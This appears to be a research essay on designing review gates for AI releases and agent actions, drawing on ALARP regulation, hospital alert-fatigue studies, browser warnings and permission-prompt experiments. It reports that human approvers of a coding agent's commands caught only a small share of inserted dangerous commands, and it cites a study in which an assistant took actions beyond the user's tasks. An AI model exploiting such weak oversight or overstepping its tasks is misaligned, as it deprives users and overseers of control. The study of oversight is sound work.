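An unacceptable risk rules out the activity, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity going. When a risk is below the lower cut-off, the regulator does not usually ask for further reductions, but the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

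In the middle region, the operator has to assess the risk with the best scientific evidence available and use the results to choose its precautions. It must reduce the remaining risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It must also review the risk periodically, in case new knowledge or techniques make further reductions possible.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A safeguard that costs £5 million and prevents expected harm worth £2 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, but the ALARP test might still require it. HSE sets no fixed ratio, and allows the disproportion to be greater when the initial risk is larger. In HSE's extreme examples, spending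 £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is plainly too much, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly justified.

In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) turns the test into two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do so? ONR does not consider whether the operator can afford the measure. Where good practice exists, following it is usually enough, but for a novel hazard it is only a starting point and the operator has to make a more detailed case.

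The British middle verdict, "tolerable", is much more demanding than "Conditional" in Luong Tuan and Sanyal's scheme, which requires only an authorised person's approval. A British operator with a tolerable risk has to look for improvements and justify each one it rejects, and this duty continues after the plant opens. The British scheme also differs from the cost calculation above because its upper limit applies even when the benefits would outweigh the expected harm.

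A duty like this can be expensive and leave people arguing about what is enough. Many stakeholders told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government, that the current reading of "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. According to NEI Magazine, the taskforce's final report recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) reproduces a ministerial statement promising an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework. The framework itself may change little, because in June 2025 HSE was republishing it and did not intend to alter its principles.

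### When nobody can estimate the risk

HSE could cite yearly death rates for construction and mining, but nobody has such figures for an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A critic could therefore fairly say that formulas containing p and L are useless for the decisions that matter most.

Very large losses make the problem worse. If L rises from 100 to 1,000,000 while B stays at 10 and r at 1, a gate with perfect reviewers should release a model when the probability that it is unsafe is below one in a million, and block it when that probability is above 0.90. If the reviewers miss 1% of unsafe releases, the upper cut-off falls to about 0.0009. If they catch only half, the whole middle band lies between 2 and 18 in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that an event has a probability below 2 in a million takes about 1.5 million independent trials in which it never happens,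 and no developer can release a model that many times.

Koessler and colleagues accept most of this objection. They note that there are few past incidents to learn from, that rare and extreme events are hard to estimate in any field, and that researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. A company that must stay below a risk limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

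Even with good data, it is hard to agree on how much risk to accept. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Koessler and colleagues recommend separating the risk estimate from the release decision. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by stating how far a release may raise the chance of a successful biological attack. They recommend that a developer first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a capability could lead to harm, and use that map to find the capability level at which the risk would be too high without more safeguards. When a new model arrives, the developer mainly tests whether it has reached that level.

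The developer still has to estimate p and L, but it does so before it has a finished model it wants to release. Koessler and colleagues think this helps prevent motivated reasoning about what risk is acceptable. The estimates also let the developer compare different dangers on a common scale. Without one, a developer might tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons just because different teams wrote the two thresholds.

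They do not want risk estimates alone to decide anything while the estimates are so unreliable. Instead, if an estimate exceeded the limit, the company could have to tell its board or a regulator, which might have a veto, or run deeper tests. They also describe using two risk thresholds, as many industries do, with specific duties when the risk falls between them. To make estimates harder to manipulate, a company could ask separate experts about separate steps of an attack, so that no one assessor controls the final figure.

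This is a good answer to the objection that risk estimates are too rough to use as a strict release rule. It is a weaker answer to the objection that they are too rough to use at all, since a bad estimate will put the capability threshold in the wrong place. But a developer that refuses to estimate risk still has to set a capability threshold, and its choice implies a view about how much harm is acceptable. Writing down even a rough range for p and L lets others see and dispute that view.

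Developers have largely followed the advice on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, finds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that capability thresholds are the most common kind for cyber risk. It gives much the same reason as Koessler and colleagues, that capabilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to it than the computing power used in training. The report also notes that several companies use tiers such as medium, high and critical, so that safeguards begin well before the risk becomes intolerable.

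These thresholds still depend partly on risk, however. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, as the report lists it, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which nobody can judge without some idea of likelihood and severity. Other companies ask whether a model gives attackers "significant" or "meaningful" help. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what counts as significant, and that it is still unclear how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Two companies with the same test results could therefore reach different verdicts.

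## What clinicians do with alerts of medium severity

The right cut-offs depend on how often reviewers stop a bad release, which none of the papers on AI release gates measured. Hospitals have much better records of how people respond to warnings. When a clinician enters a prescription, software compares it with the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if two of them may interact. Many systems grade these alerts by severity and log whether the clinician changed the order or overrode the alert. A medium-severity alert is a middle verdict on a prescription, between no alert and a severe one, and researchers have counted how clinicians responded to thousands of these alerts.

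### How many alerts there are

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. There were 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or about 187 a day for each occupied bed. Nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled one of six heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false.

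The monitors also grade their alarms. A "crisis" beeps three times, over and over, and a "warning" beeps twice. From the published counts, about 82% of the checked crisis alarms were false, compared with 93% of the warnings. (One patient produced 45% of all the checked alarms, so another month could look quite different.)

More than half of those warnings were for one condition, accelerated ventricular rhythm. The manufacturer's default for it was a silent message, but the hospital had raised it to a warning, the middle grade. The alarm sounded 4,361 times in the month. About 95% of these alarms were false, and under treatment guidelines the correct ones needed no treatment either.

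Newer devices have similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some staff ignored alarms or turned them off.

Clinicians override most prescribing alerts, even though they see fewer of them than monitor alarms. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues put the override rate for drug safety alerts at 49% to 96%. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites the same range. McKnight's reported on a study of nearly 3,000 doctors in three US states, who overrode more than 90% of almost 235,000 interaction alerts in nine months of 2006. The rate has hardly changed since then. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical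 Decision Support Systems* reports a rate of 92% for 7,098 alerts at one hospital and lists other recent studies with rates of 91% to 96%.

### Why an override can be correct

A doctor may override a drug interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble, or because the doctor has already ordered the blood test that the alert recommends. An override rate of nine in ten therefore doesn't show that doctors ignore good advice that often.

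In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, the researchers judged that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Doctors had not acted on the alerts that justified action. The others were either irrelevant to the patient or about problems the doctor was already dealing with.

If that ratio held elsewhere, a doctor who overrode 91% of alerts could be right every time. Another doctor who accepted a random 9% would have the same override rate but miss about nine in ten of the alerts that mattered. So the override rate alone can't show whether clinicians are using the alerts well.

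Moderate alerts are especially hard to score because the software often doesn't recommend stopping a drug. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) compares how different databases rate the same 130 prescriptions. One database recommended monitoring for 66% of the interactions, a change of dose for 18%, and avoiding the combination for only 4%. But Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, counted an alert as accepted only if the clinician dropped one of the two drugs. A doctor who responded to a moderate alert by keeping both drugs and arranging the recommended monitoring would count as having overridden it.

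The databases also disagree about which interactions are moderate. One rated 45% of the interactions it found as major and 52% as moderate, while another rated 5.5% as major and 74% as moderate. Wright and colleagues note that experts agree about the most and least severe interactions, but not about many of those in between. An override may therefore reflect a reasonable disagreement with whoever graded the drug pair.

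Alerts that clinicians mostly override can still do some good. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* reviews evidence up to April 2023 for AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency. It found moderately strong evidence linking prescribing software with such alerts to fewer medication errors, and weaker evidence linking it to less harm from drugs. It also found that whether overrides were appropriate depended largely on the type of alert.

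Other overrides are mistakes. Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which experts reviewed patient records to find inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time.

### Grades that change what the clinician must do

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals over the same year. Both used the same service to check for interactions, and together they produced 71,350 alerts. One hospital presented alerts differently according to severity, with a hard stop for the most severe, while the other presented them all the same way.

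Clinicians accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the hospital with graded alerts and 10% at the other. They accepted 100% and 34% of the most severe alerts, respectively, but at the first hospital a hard stop left them no choice. They could override moderate alerts at both hospitals, and they accepted them nearly three times as often where the grades had different consequences.

*Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes how such a scheme worked in 31 primary care practices of Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group. After a Level 1 alert, the clinician had to drop one of the drugs. After a Level 2 alert, the clinician could keep both but had to give a reason. A Level 3 alert was a line of text on the prescribing screen that needed no response. In a year, the practices had 73 alerts at Level 1, 3,770 at Level 2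 and 12,760 at Level 3, so more than three quarters of the alerts did not interrupt the clinician.

Clinicians there accepted 46% of Level 2 alerts, but the rate varied a lot with the drugs involved. They accepted 63% of the alerts about one common pair, a muscle relaxant and a painkiller, and only 28% of those about another.

Wright and colleagues studied the reverse change. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had used a similar scheme in its own record system. In 2015 it moved to a commercial system from Epic, with a standard database of interactions. As the hospital set it up, every alert interrupted the clinician, who could override it without giving a reason. The three grades differed only in colour, icon and label.

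| | Grades with different consequences | Grades without different consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe, Paterno and colleagues | 100% accepted | 34% accepted |
| Moderate, Paterno and colleagues | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe, Wright and colleagues | 100% | 8.4% |
| Moderate, Wright and colleagues | 29.3% | 7.5% |

After the change, clinicians accepted severe and moderate alerts at almost the same rate, so the colours and labels seem to have made little difference. Patient Safety Solutions describes a similar result in an outpatient study, where a high severity grade raised the acceptance rate only slightly.

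The new database gave many more alerts, and more of them may have been unimportant, which would lower the acceptance rate even if clinicians were as careful as before. To test this, Wright and colleagues looked at drug pairs that both systems graded as moderate. Acceptance still fell, from 29.6% to 8.9% for the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole, and from 31.7% to 17.9% for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin.

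Several other things changed at the same time, however. The old system showed the alert as soon as the clinician chose a drug, and the new one waited until the clinician signed the order, when most of the work was done. The new system also let clinicians override a whole batch of alerts with one click. Wright and colleagues think the loss of distinct grades probably mattered most. They rely partly on Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals, which they wrongly describe as a change over time in one system. The two hospitals may also have differed in their staff and patients.

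The possible benefit of distinct grades also has more than one explanation. Clinicians may take a moderate alert more seriously when it requires a reason and a minor one does not, or they may be interrupted less often. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on the same two-hospital comparison, gives the second explanation. A hospital that wants to keep its grades but show fewer alerts would need to know which explanation is right.

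### What happens when a hospital removes alerts

In March 2016 the Brigham hid its lowest grade of alert unless a clinician asked to see it. The number of interaction alerts that interrupted clinicians fell by half. Clinicians then accepted 9.2% of moderate alerts, up from 6.9%, and 12.7% of severe ones, up from 9.1%.

That is a small gain compared with the 22-point fall in acceptance of moderate alerts after the hospital changed systems. The number of alerts therefore explains only part of the fall, though clinicians were still getting almost three times as many interruptions as under the old system. Wright and colleagues also suggest that once clinicians stop trusting the alerts, removing some of them may not restore that trust.

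Until January 2014, the software at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore showed "intermediate" and "severe" drug interaction alerts in the same window, font and colour as other medication alerts. The hospital then stopped showing the intermediate ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. Among orders that triggered a single alert, the acceptance rate for interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

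However, the number of accepted interaction alerts in that group fell from 398 to 175. Across all kinds of medication alert, clinicians cancelled about 2,900 orders, down from 3,300, even though they placed slightly more orders. The hospital's acceptance rate improved, but clinicians changed fewer prescriptions. The study did not measure patient outcomes, so nobody knows whether the lost changes would have helped anyone.

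Even the rise in the acceptance rate may not reflect a change in clinicians' behaviour. The researchers could not separate intermediate from severe alerts in the earlier period. If clinicians had always accepted about 4% of severe alerts and fewer of the intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would be enough to raise the average. Clinicians did not become more likely to accept other warnings. Their acceptance rate stayed at 7.7% for alerts about duplicate drugs and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy alerts.

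A randomised trial in nine intensive care units, published in *The Lancet* in January 2024, gives stronger evidence that removing the right alerts helps. It measured which drugs patients were given rather than how clinicians responded to alerts. According to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, limiting alerts to high-risk drug combinations reduced the number of times patients received such a combination by 12%.

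Much of the other evidence on prescribing alerts is weaker. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review published in October 2025, covers 13 randomised trials and 56 before-and-after studies. Only two of the trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes.

### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

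People often blame high override rates on "alert fatigue", but the term covers at least two problems. Clinicians may get so many uninformative alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones. They may also respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it. A hospital could address the first problem by cutting alerts, but the second might require redesigning the alert.

Ancker and colleagues studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. Each year, the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders, such as those for vaccines or cancer screening, and nearly 1,000 drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated something the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

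The results fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. Ancker and colleagues had no direct measure of whether an alert was useful, so they treated repeats as a rough sign of uninformative alerts. They also compared clinicians with one another, and those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways.

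Ancker and colleagues found no sign that reminders wore off. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six new reminders. That one was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in later had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and they cite a randomised study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

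A clinician's response to the first alert predicted later ones. Clinicians who overrode a reminder had an 87.9% chance of overriding each repeat for the same patient, compared with 51.9% for those who accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. This could be habit, but the original reason for the override may also have still applied. Similarly, *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before.

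### Alerts that are hard to dismiss

If clinicians dismiss most soft stops, a hospital could use hard stops more often. Brian Strom and colleagues tested something close to this at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007, for the combination of warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which raises the risk of bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, where Strom worked, he called the combination "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

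The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. In the control group, the hospitals followed their usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

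Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group and to 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The desired response was about four times as common with the near-hard stop, but clinicians still reordered the drug after more than two in five of those alerts.

The university's ethics board ended the trial early because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had not received a drug they needed in time. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. There was about one known delay for every 28 desired responses. None of the four patients was harmed.

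The trial's main measure could not have revealed this problem, because it would count giving up on an order as a desired response whether or not the order was necessary. The researchers found the delays only because they were also monitoring patients. The measure could also undercount desired responses in the control group, since it would miss an order that a clinician changed after a pharmacist called half an hour later.

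The ethics board at first rejected the study because it thought the near-hard stop would so obviously work that giving some patients the usual procedure would be unethical. After the trial, the hospitals kept using pharmacists' calls for this drug combination. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

In 2018, Powers and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence on hard stops. According to TechTarget, they concluded that hard stops have an important role but that hospitals should assess possible harms carefully and involve users in the design. In one study they reviewed, clinicians had accepted the hard stops well, probably because there were so few of them. Hard stops were also rare in the Boston practices, where they made up only 73 of 16,603 alerts.

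### Applying this to AI releases

A prescriber usually responds to an alert within seconds and may see a thousand or more in a year. Senior staff at a frontier developer may spend days deciding whether to release a model and make about one such decision a month. The evidence on overload therefore applies much more to busy automated gates, like the one Netflix expected to make thousands of judgments a day, than to decisions about frontier models. Senior staff can also order more tests, which a doctor with a patient in the room often can't.

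A team also cannot use acceptance rates as catch rates. The Brigham's 7.5% acceptance rate is a share of all moderate alerts, including those that clinicians were right to override. It therefore can't be compared with the threshold in the earlier cut-off example, where review was worthwhile only if reviewers caught more than 11% of unsafe releases. To find its own catch rate, an AI team would have to go back over a sample of the releases its reviewers saw and work out which ones were unsafe.

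The findings about design are more likely to apply to AI releases, because they depend less on volume. A verdict of "warn" that differs from "pass" only in colour will probably have little effect on an AI team either. A team could require a written reason for going ahead, as the Boston practices did. But clinicians using the Brigham's old system could choose "will monitor as recommended" as a reason, and Wright and colleagues did not check whether any monitoring followed. An AI team that approves a release on condition of monitoring needs a way to check whether the monitoring happened.

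Timing may matter even more in AI release decisions than in hospitals. Wright and colleagues suggest that clinicians were more reluctant to change an order at signing because they had already put work into it. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) also described quickly dismissing alerts that came at the wrong moment. A developer that gets a worrying test result a week before launch has invested far more than a clinician writing an order, so the pressure to proceed is probably greater, though the hospital studies can't show by how much.

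Repeated warnings are another likely problem, since a team that updates an agent every week may see the same warning each time. A good reason for overriding it last week may still hold, but the agent may have changed since, so a reviewer should check the reason before relying on it again.

The Philadelphia trial also shows that blocking too much can be harmful. When an AI release is delayed, often the only loss is time and money, but some releases are urgent, such as an update that closes a security hole in an agent already in use. If a gate has a hard stop, someone with the authority to lift it has to be reachable within hours.

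## What security staff, web users and programmers do with warnings

The hospital studies could rarely show whether a clinician was right to dismiss an alert. The right response to some computer warnings is clearer. Nearly every website that a browser flags for malware is dangerous, and in an experiment with an AI coding agent, researchers can insert a command that nobody should approve. Studies of these warnings come closer to measuring a catch rate.

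### Security alerts

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, where analysts check alarms from software that looks for intrusions. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and then interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often produce false positives.

In the interviews, analysts explained that "false positive" covers two things. A false alarm is a warning with no security event behind it. A "benign trigger" is a warning that correctly reports something the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. The analysts attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers, which may help explain why analysts in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues did not consider false positives a major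 problem.

A better detector would produce fewer false alarms, but it would still flag the old version of Java. To stop that alert, someone has to replace the software or decide that the organisation can accept the risk. AI release gates can have the same problem. A rule against reading customer records will flag an agent whose job is to read them, and more testing won't remove that warning.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 employees of one security operations centre on real alarms from their own workplace. They correctly separated real problems from false ones in 83% of cases, but could hardly ever give a correct justification. The figure is rough because only 12 people took part, but the study suggests that a gate which requires a written reason for an override may collect poor reasons even for good decisions.

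The number of alerts that nobody investigates is harder to determine. Companies that sell security software publish survey figures, but they have a stake in the results, and there seem to be no independent counts from 2025 or 2026.

An alert can also be correct, reach the right people and still lead to no action. Alahmadi and colleagues recount how attackers broke into the network of the US retailer Target in 2013 and installed malware to steal customers' card details. Target had installed a $1.6 million detection tool months earlier, and it detected the malware. Analysts in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the security centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing.

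The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Most security centres avoid automatic responses because a mistaken one could disrupt the business. Switching the function off in effect replaced an automatic block with a warning, so Target's protection depended on someone in Minneapolis believing the alarm.

### Browser warnings

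If a browser has conclusive evidence of an attack, it shows an error page that the user can't get past. Browsers also have a middle verdict for possible false alarms, a full-page warning that the user can click through. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome to count what people did after 25.4 million of these warnings in May and June 2013.

| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
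|---|---|---|
| Malware and phishing | About a tenth | Just under a quarter |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

A browser shows a certificate warning when it can't confirm a website's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but there are also many harmless causes. Felt's *Improving SSL warnings* lists several, including a wrong clock on the user's computer and the login page of a public wifi network.

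Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, so most people who clicked through took a real risk. Users heeded these warnings at least three times in four, whereas clinicians override about nine in ten prescribing alerts. Certificate warnings were much less reliable, and people clicked through them much more often. This is consistent with people learning which warnings to trust, although the warnings also looked different and described different dangers.

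Two differences between the browsers' certificate warnings could explain much of the gap between 33% and 70%. Chrome users could dismiss the warning with one click, while Firefox users needed three. Chrome also repeated the warning on every visit, but Firefox saved the user's decision by default.

Whether a browser remembers a user's decision to click through a warning affects its click-through rate, even if people make the same choices. Suppose ten people reach a site with a faulty certificate. Five leave for good, and the other five click through on that visit and on four later ones. Chrome, which repeats the warning on each visit, would show 30 warnings and record 25 click-throughs, or 83%. Firefox, which remembers the first decision, would show ten warnings and record five click-throughs, or 50%. Anyone comparing override rates between two release gates should check whether both count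 repeated warnings in the same way.

The number of clicks a warning requires can't fully explain how often users click through it. Chrome users clicked through malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one.

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, using visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice. In a test on a limited number of users, 30.9% heeded the old warning and 58.3% heeded the new one, according to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*. After the full release, the share who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. However, the new warning was no easier for ordinary users to understand.

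So more people turned back, but they probably got no better at telling an attack from a wrongly set clock. That is good if the warning is nearly always right. But in a release gate where most warnings are false alarms, a more persuasive warning would mainly delay sound releases.

### Getting used to a warning

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with brain scans and eye tracking over a working week. Attention dropped during the week, although it partly recovered between days. In the paper's three-week field experiment with permission warnings, people heeded the standard ones much less often by the end.

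Adherence fell more slowly when the warnings changed appearance between showings. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that people followed changing warnings "20 percent more of the time". The effect of repetition may depend on the kind of warning, since Ancker and colleagues found no sign that most clinical reminders became less effective with repetition.

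People are also more likely to ignore a warning about a website they know. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users clicked through a fifth of malware warnings on average, but consistently heeded those about sites they had not visited before. A team that has run an agent for months without trouble may also be quick to dismiss a warning about its next version. A new colour might get the team to notice the warning, but a note of what has changed since the last version would give them something to check.

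### Google's case for abolishing warnings

Programmers get warnings from compilers, which turn code into working programs, and from other tools that search code for likely faults. *Rethinking errors, warnings, and lints* (2022) notes that programmers disagree widely about whether to treat every warning as an error. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google's developers had ignored compiler warnings, so a compiler check there either stops the build or doesn't appear in the compiler's output.

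Sadowski and colleagues give several reasons why developers ignore code-checking tools. The tool may be slow or separate from their normal work, or the finding may not tell them what to do. False positives may have destroyed their trust. The reported fault may be possible in theory but never occur in practice.

The strongest argument for having only two verdicts is that a warning nobody acts on takes up time and prevents nothing. If a check is reliable enough that developers should always obey it, the company can make it a hard stop. Showing warnings from less reliable checks teaches people to ignore other warnings.

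But Google abolished warnings only in the compiler. It still shows developers less certain findings when they send code to a colleague for review, and Sadowski and colleagues report that engineers fix thousands of these findings a day "by their own choice". An engineer who worked on one of Google's compilers writes in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019) that Google typically requires a false positive rate below 10%.

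Facebook's experience also suggests that optional warnings can work if they arrive at the right moment. The team behind Infer, its code-checking tool, first reviewed the findings by hand for relevance, but developers fixed almost none of them. According to TechBeacon, developers fixed over 70% when the team showed them results from the same analysis during code review, while they were still working on the code.

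Many checks are too unreliable to block changes automatically but find enough real faults that developers should see the results. Suppose a check flags 100 changes and 60 have real faults. Blocking all 100 would stop 40 sound changes, while hiding the results would leave developers without a warning about the 60 faults. A developer who knows the code can often tell the real faults from the false alarms in a few minutes.

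Google's approach also needs a lot of data. The company can watch how developers respond to thousands of findings and withdraw any check that performs badly. A frontier AI developer makes too few release decisions to do that. If it allowed only hard stops with a proven record, it would have to discard most of its evidence about dangerous abilities.

Google's definition of a false positive would also be risky in that setting. Sadowski and colleagues count a finding as an "effective false positive" if developers did not take positive action after seeing it. A correct finding that a developer misunderstood therefore counts as false, while an incorrect one that led to clearer code does not. This is sensible for a code checker because it makes the tool's builders responsible for producing usable warnings. But an AI developer whose staff ignored every warning about a dangerous model would, by this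 definition, count all of those warnings as false.

### Why a 97% approval rate can mislead

An AI coding agent needs permission for some actions, such as deleting a file or running a command. The software can allow the action, deny it or ask the user. Asking is a middle verdict, and users may have to answer dozens of these prompts a day.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

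Like the override rates in hospitals, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most of the requests are probably harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who approved them all without reading would approve 100%.

An experiment with a different kind of agent shows how much the mix of requests matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group, which had to approve or deny every action, approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others.

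That group approved about 73% of all requests. If only one request in 100 had gone beyond the task and the participants had behaved the same way, they would have approved about 94%. That is close to Anthropic's figures, but they would still have stopped about 60% of the unrequested actions.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. So users do object when they have something substantial to judge, though the plans may also have been wrong more often than the individual commands.

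### How many dangerous commands people catch

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic needed some requests that they should refuse. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did not run the command.)

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

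Testers also did worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The earlier example, which used invented costs, set the minimum useful rate at 11%. By that standard, these testers were barely useful on average and worse than useless late in a session.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, but the testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. In a laboratory study of browser warnings that Akhawe and Felt describe, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. Developers working on their own code may do better than 13.6%, though nobody has published a similar test of them. Anthropic also sells the automated check, so it has an interest in the comparison.

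Developers describe their own habits more favourably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Reading only the risky requests carefully would be a sensible way to save time if people could recognise them at a glance, but Anthropic's result suggests that they often can't.

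Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest.

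Wu and colleagues found in a survey that developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. They suggest that inspecting changes helps because it gives people something concrete to check. The survey can't show whether this habit makes people more careful or whether careful people are more likely to have it.

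### Do reviewers become less careful over months?

Reviewing a finished piece of code is closer to a release decision than approving a command, which takes seconds. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

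Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the results better than justified trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more.

That argument is weak, since better code also needs fewer comments. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not measure the quality of the code. But they found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks, and so received better work. A team could separate trust from habit by occasionally putting a known fault into the code and checking whether reviewers notice, as Anthropic did with its commands.

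### Replacing the prompt

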